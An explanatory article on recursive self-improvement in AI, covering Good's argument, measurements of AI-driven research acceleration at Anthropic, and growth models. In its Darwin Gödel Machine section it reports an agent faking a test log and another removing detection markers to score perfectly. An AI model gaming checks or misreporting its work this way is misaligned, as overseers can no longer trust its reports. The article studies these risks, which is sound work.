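# Recursive self-improvement of AI and its effect on what humans can discover and get wrong

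## What is recursive self-improvement, and why might it matter so much?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next ones. Most technologies lack this property. A faster car does not help engineers design the next car, but an AI system that writes better code or picks better experiments can help build its successor. The process can be recursive even if people still do much of the work and AI shortens only some of the steps.

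Recursive self-improvement attracts interest because of what could happen if the loop ran fast. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The growth does not have to be infinite, or even last long, to meet this definition. Such an explosion might reach superintelligence, the level of ability at which a system far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement can also occur without either result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, including loops that only multiply the speed of progress and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

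### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it. They come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. People can build such a machine.
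2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until machine intelligence has left human intelligence far behind. (Later authors dispute this step.)
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

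The philosopher David Chalmers spells out an argument for step 4 in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design something better than anything they can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something better than itself. The same holds for its successor, so long as greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill in design. But the improvements may still add up to little, even if each machine is better than the last. To reach superintelligence, Chalmers also needs the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

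He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he names several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may shrink. In his example of shrinking returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is then better than the one that designed it, but the gains multiply to no more than about 21% in total, however many generations there are. If each generation instead gained 10%, a hundred generations would multiply the starting level almost 14,000 times.

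Those percentages assume a scale for intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that almost any scale on which the argument works has a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He replies that the thesis only needs to hold for one type of machine that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, and not for all possible systems or all the way to infinity. That is much easier to believe, but it is still a claim about how AI research progresses, and defining an ultraintelligent machine can't establish it. Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

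Some quotations of step 5 leave out its condition. Chalmers's extract stops at the "last invention", while Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the whole sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The condition is strange because it depends on the machine for instructions on controlling the machine, so people would have to trust the answer before they could check it independently.

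Good (1959) had already seen the danger in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early neural networks. He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and thought the outcome could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He still opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

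### The idea before and after Good

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked when a machine could build another as complex as itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that he supposed there is a critical size. Below that size each machine builds a simpler one and the line degenerates, while above it a machine can build one more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive". In a 1951 lecture, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. Good added the idea that what grows is the machines' skill at design.

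Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, expressed the argument in equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined artificial researchers helping to make computers cheaper, which would allow more artificial researchers. His model required a great many machines about as clever as a person, but none that were cleverer.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He saw no reason why progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The word "singularity" has since taken on several meanings. Some people use it for any bewildering technological change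 and others for growth that literally reaches infinity, while Chalmers reserves it for Good's mechanism.

The term "recursive self-improvement" goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 described a "seed AI" that would improve its own capacity to improve, as well as its performance at particular tasks. In 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson over how local and how sudden the process would be. Yudkowsky thought that a single system might pull ahead of the rest of the world in a short time, while Hanson expected gains to accumulate across many systems and firms. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast the dispute as one about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its intelligence to get more of it. The open question is how much intelligence each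 round adds. This is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, put in economic terms. In 2010, Chalmers had broken the argument into premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) focused on Good's proviso, which it called the control problem, and urged people to solve it before they build such a system.

Predictions of when this would happen have mostly been wrong so far. Good (1962) guessed 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Chalmers, Good later said 2000, and Yudkowsky said 2021 in 1996. Vinge expected it by 2030. The missed dates do not refute the mechanism, but they suggest that very little about timing can be inferred from the mechanism alone.

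### What can improve, and by what route

An AI system can become "more capable" in several ways. One is by thinking better, so that it reaches ideas a weaker system would not reach however long it worked. Good gave a small example in 1962. A program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by showing that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image. Good counted this among the computer proofs that were better than any the programmers would have thought of.

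AI systems could also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers quotes a calculation of Yudkowsky's from 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience them, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says that physical limits would stop any real process well short of infinite speed, though not necessarily anywhere near human speed.

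AI systems can also be copied. Solomonoff pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train, but later ones would cost very little because its memory could be transferred to them quickly. He estimated that ten thousand copies of a machine with human-level ability would come close to matching the whole computer science community of his day.

The cost of each unit of work can also fall. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing would keep halving every four years or so. In Ord's modern version of the point, the total amount of AI labour is the computing power a developer devotes to it multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. If a new method halves the computing a task takes, the same chips can do the work of twice as many artificial researchers. Much of the recent mathematical work on intelligence explosions uses efficiency as its measure of improvement, because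 efficiency is far easier to measure than intelligence. Ord objects that such models describe a "labour explosion", and that a model of growth in intelligence itself is still missing. He allows that they may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence.

These gains can come by three routes. The most direct is software, where AI finds better algorithms or training methods for the next system. Ord's examples include an AI system that in 2022 designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is what neural networks spend most of their computing on. AI could also design better chips so that its successors run faster, which is the assumption behind Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doublings. And it could help to produce more chips, for instance by planning and running the factories. Solomonoff expected his artificial computer scientists to "help speed the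 construction of the new machines". The routes differ most in how long they take. A new algorithm can go into use as soon as someone has tested it, but a new chip must first be manufactured, and a new factory must be built.

### A program that rewrites itself, or a laboratory that needs fewer people

The phrase "self-improvement" brings to mind a program that edits its own code. Early attempts at this had little success. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had not managed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several problem areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. The idea has gone further in theory. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change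 is beneficial. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented it, and that there were large practical obstacles to using it as a path to AI.

Some authors define recursive self-improvement narrowly. Zhang and colleagues use a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is self-modification, as when a computer virus keeps altering its code to escape detection without getting better at anything. The next is weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better using a fixed method but eventually reaches diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the method of improvement also improves. Zhang and colleagues say no deployed system has convincingly achieved this.

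Ord's inclusive usage covers a much more ordinary case, in which a company's staff use an AI system to help write code and run experiments as they train a new system. The new system then takes on a larger part of the same work. No program edits itself, and the new system may share nothing with the old one. Ord counts everything from a laboratory where humans still do almost all of the work to one where AI does all of it.

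Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but under that wider usage a laboratory can start the loop with systems that are worse than its staff at most things and useful at a few. Chalmers also allowed that the recursive path could in principle begin below human level, though he found it unclear whether any such system could manage it. People are slower than software, so their part in the work slows the loop and gives them some chance to notice when it is going wrong. That chance shrinks as AI takes over more of the work and the loop speeds up.

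### Two claims that need their own support

The case that recursive self-improvement matters outside the AI industry rests on the claims that more intelligence widens what people can know and do, and that it increases the size of the mistakes they can make. If AI systems only got better at making AI systems, the subject would concern few people outside the industry.

Solomonoff considered both the benefits and the dangers. He imagined a scientific community a hundred times larger, which could produce in a single year all the major advances he listed from the previous hundred years: relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. Any one of these might take a person years to understand. He also thought people had used nuclear energy badly, despite having many years to think about it. *Intelligence Explosion*, a review of the evidence by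 Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), draws the same contrast more starkly, arguing that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously.

The definition of recursive self-improvement guarantees neither claim, because it covers growth only in the ability to make more capable AI. Chalmers separates two capacities, G and H. G is the capacity that improves itself, such as skill at programming. H is something people care about, such as the capacity to do science. An explosion in G raises H only to the extent that the two are correlated, and whether they are is a substantive question for any given H. Chalmers finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness, and he doubts that wisdom would follow as readily as skill at calculation. He adds that it may be enough if better designers can build other systems that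 have H. Even within science, growth in G might help with some problems and not others. An associate editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a note to it, warning that some problems might stay intractable for a very long time even for a very good artificial intelligence. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the general worry does not depend on it.

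The claim about mistakes also has gaps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous. The harm a system can do also depends on how far it acts without supervision, what it has access to, which safeguards surround it, and whether people can recover afterwards. They argue that each link from a first failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. One reason Ord gives for why recursive self-improvement in particular could be dangerous is that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. That might not happen if AI helped with the safeguards as much as with the capabilities. Solomonoff hoped for something similar. He expected very intelligent machines to explain new technologies to people and to predict the results of social action far better than anyone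 can now, but he was not certain that people would use the predictions wisely.

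## How much do AI systems already contribute to building better ones?

AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones, mostly as assistants to human researchers. At Anthropic, one of the leading developers, they write most of the code. They can also run small machine-learning experiments overnight without help. People still set the research priorities, and AI cannot yet handle the most important parts of training a large model by itself. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress, because the companies hold most of the evidence. The most thorough outside estimate, from November 2026, is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the increase.

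### A loop that fits on one chip

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent do research on language models. An agent is an AI system that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. Autoresearch has three main files. The human writes the first, a page of plain English instructions about what to explore and which limits to respect. The agent edits the second, which contains a small language model and the procedure for training it. The third prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The agent also may not install new software packages (TechnTrek, 2026).

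Data Science Dojo sets out the loop in steps:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training file, which is about 630 lines long.
2. It decides on a change, such as a different network design, and edits the file.
3. It trains the small model for exactly five minutes.
4. It reads off the score and the peak memory use.
5. If the score improved, the agent saves the change, and the next experiment starts from there. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

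The score, "validation bits per byte", is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not see in training. Lower is better, because a model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Counting per byte lets the agent compare models that split text into different units. The fixed five minutes gives every design the same time budget, as Garry's List stresses, but it also favours changes that help quickly over those that only help after a day of training.

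In *AutoResearch Explorer*, Karpathy expects an agent to run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. Many of them will fail. Some apparent gains may also be luck, since an agent that tries a hundred changes against the same test text will sometimes find one that happens to suit that text.

Autoresearch automates real research work, but it does not improve the agent that does the work. The agent improves a small model that is far too weak to take its place. Any improvement in how the agent does research has to come from outside, for instance from a person who rewrites its instructions or switches to a newer agent.

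### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and colleagues described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), automates more of the self-improvement process. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests each change on programming problems instead of requiring a proof that the change is an improvement.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the surrounding code that gives it tools and sets the steps it follows. The agent reviews records of its own failures, then proposes and makes a change to that surrounding code. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system then picks the next parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A mediocre version can therefore lead to a good one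 several generations later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the changes were ordinary, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, or producing several solutions and choosing among them. Versions of the experiment without the self-editing or without the archive gained less.

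The experiment assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving its own code, an assumption much like Chalmers's proportionality thesis. This is plausible here because editing an agent is itself a coding task. But the language model inside the agent and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. The gains came from making better use of a fixed model, and a system like this would eventually need a better model to keep improving.

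The system also cheated. One agent claimed to have run tests that it had not run, and wrote a fake log in which they had passed. The researchers then gave the system the task of reducing such false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the checker had nothing to detect. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to track. The researchers caught it because the changes were short enough to read.

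### More code, and how much more research?

The large developers run the same kind of loop with thousands of people and far more computing power, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its working software) in May. An engineer typically directs and reviews this work, so the figure is little evidence of how much Claude decides what to build.

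Anthropic also stated in the post that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware points out that all the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Another result in the post is closer to autoresearch. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. The task matters for building AI, but it suits an agent unusually well because there is a single number to improve. Training a new model 52 times faster would require similar gains in everything else that training involves.

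Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used standard economic models to try to estimate how much eight times as much code would increase research output. For example, if a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, and grows with the square root of each, then eight times the code with everything else unchanged gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The gain is smaller if research depends less on code. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every model he considered.

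That conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, and Anthropic's caveat gives a reason to doubt this. If code takes less effort to write, people will write some that they would not have bothered with before. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. Speed can rise more than value if the extra tasks are less useful. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group surveyed. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

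Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR criticised the survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

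Anthropic appeared to endorse the claim of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out a strict reading of that claim, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour. The speed-up would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

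### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Even a correct figure for individual productivity would not show how fast the models improve. Researchers may do their own work faster but still have to wait for a training run, or spend the time they save on ideas that lead nowhere. METR therefore tried to measure the pace of progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

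Anthropic initiated the review and invited METR, which took no payment. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations, though the companies it works with have given it free access to models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

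Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team worked from records and interviews. The team did not try out the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

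The unreleased models affected this result. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, so it could include several that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that METR's figure is higher because it added newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could validly be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule this out. According to Brinsa, METR claims only that the internal models make a lasting change look more plausible.

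The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of models. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

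METR therefore treated the benchmarks as one part of the evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The index could exaggerate the change, because it favours tasks with easily checked answers and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also understate the change, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

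### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A laboratory can also go faster because it hires more people, buys more chips or has an unusually productive year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. That figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

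The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more of them. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's work does not carry over directly to the company.

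Readers cannot check the attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on information it could not show. It wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

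Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This argument has some force, because a real method for accelerating AI research would be dangerous to share. It would also suit any company that wanted to keep its methods from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

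### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic uses a doubling of research speed as a reference point when it assesses the risks of automated research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

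METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

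In September, Anthropic said that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration can be reconciled with this because it includes every cause. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8. The acceleration METR measured also may not be sustained, since some of its data came from models that finished training only in September or October.

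But the margin is very small. If the total acceleration were 3, which METR would not find surprising, the same 80% would put AI's contribution at 2.6. If the total were 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.24. METR also thought the interviews and surveys by themselves pointed to a doubling from AI use. So Anthropic's statement may have been accurate, but the evidence is too imprecise to show that the company was still below the threshold.

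In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion paper about the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

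These estimates have risen quickly. Mowshowitz recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Part of the rise may reflect better data about the same events, so the acceleration itself may not have grown as fast as the estimates.

### Research without a person in charge

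Most of the acceleration METR describes comes from AI that helps people do research. An AI system that could take a research project from question to result would be a much larger step towards a self-improvement loop that runs without people.

Anthropic tries to measure AI's contribution by rating how much of its research work Claude "leads". In September 2026 it put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude can count as leading work that people supervise. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the result. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

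OpenAI announced in the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Such a system can save a lot of labour, but people have to choose the tasks, define them well and help with many of them. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

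Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a full research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). In their "shadow evaluations," agents receive the research question behind a paper that is not yet public, so they cannot look up the answer, and the paper's original authors, who know the problem well, can judge the result. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such projects, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

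Two projects are a very small sample, and both laboratories have released stronger models since. The judges also had their own answer in mind, which might have made them harder to please. Still, this is one of the few tests in which outsiders judged a complete piece of AI research, and the result is consistent with what METR heard inside Anthropic. Agents that can do all the engineering would save researchers a lot of time even if they could not yet produce a paper worth accepting.

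The writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap in OpenAI's data. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the company's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat while scores on standard benchmarks were climbing. If newer models were improving as fast at everyday research as on benchmarks, that line should rise too. His reading covers one chart from OpenAI and METR's estimate covers another company, so both can be right. METR also limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the gains extend beyond them.

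According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would halt further progress in the next twelve months. However, its view of these limits had changed several times over eleven weeks, and it was not very confident in its final view.

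## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fizzle out?

A laboratory that doubles its pace once and then holds it is working faster but no longer accelerating. METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before would fit either a one-time increase or the start of a longer acceleration. Acceleration can continue only if each improvement increases research capacity by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. It is self-sustaining if it continues even when human labour and computing power stop growing.

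### The condition for acceleration

Most recent models of this balance start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, for research in which ideas get harder to find:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, so when A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to get the same result. The rate of progress is the amount by which A rises per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each one is.

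The exponent λ (lambda) covers crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for it. The exponent β (beta) covers the depletion of easy ideas. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate in percentage terms:

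growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year, but if β = 1, its rate of improvement halves each time A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors that β is above zero, so steady growth requires ever more research effort.

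Suppose AI supplies that effort by doing all the research, while computing power stays fixed. Whenever A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

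Researchers can estimate r before any laboratory is fully automated, because r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the workforce L and the technology A have both grown at steady rates, the growth of L^λ must have exactly offset the growth of A^β, so A must have doubled λ/β times for each doubling of L.

The table shows what happens at λ = 1 if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

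| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Second doubling takes | 9.5 months | 16 months |
| Third doubling takes | 7.6 months | 22 months |
| Fourth doubling takes | 6 months | 29 months |
| Eleventh doubling takes | 5 weeks | 19.5 years |

At r = 0.7 the loop fizzles out, but a loop below the threshold can still produce far more progress than people would have made without its AI labour. For a human team of fixed size facing the same β, each doubling would multiply the growth rate by only 0.37.

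Ord defines r differently, as the exponent 1 + λ − β that A has once AI supplies the labour. With λ = 1 and β = 0.67, his r is 1.33, while the usual r is 1.5. Both cross 1 when λ = β.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of AI research. Their central estimates for three subfields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But the 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a loop that fizzles out.

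Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate how fast a fully automated loop would run if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Better software alone currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that pace, progress would be ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

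The λ of 1.40 looks odd. In Jones's equation λ is normally at most 1, since crowding can only make additional researchers less useful, whereas 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 1 and β were lower, so that r stayed the same, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months to arrive.

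The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about half a million tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million artificial researchers, or 2 to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while frontier companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than current systems do.

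The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the years they cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. This would make the estimates too high for a loop with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers, and an error in how fast that number grew would lead directly to an error in r. Perhaps the largest assumption is that the equation still holds at the growth rates of an intelligence explosion. Economists have checked it against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower.

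Economists have used similar models to argue the other way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and the loop still accelerates as long as β is below λ.

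### How much does each new model help?

Estimates of r describe a laboratory that AI already runs by itself. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three numbers:

1. **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It plays the part of r, except that research effort here includes computing power as well as labour. They put it at 1, because both had been roughly tripling every year.
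2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their estimate, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. **The effect of capability on research**, which is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this number, so they work out how large it would have to be.

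Self-improvement can sustain itself if each one-point gain in a model's score makes research about 15% more productive. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which would then roughly double the research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to become 15% more productive at research by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

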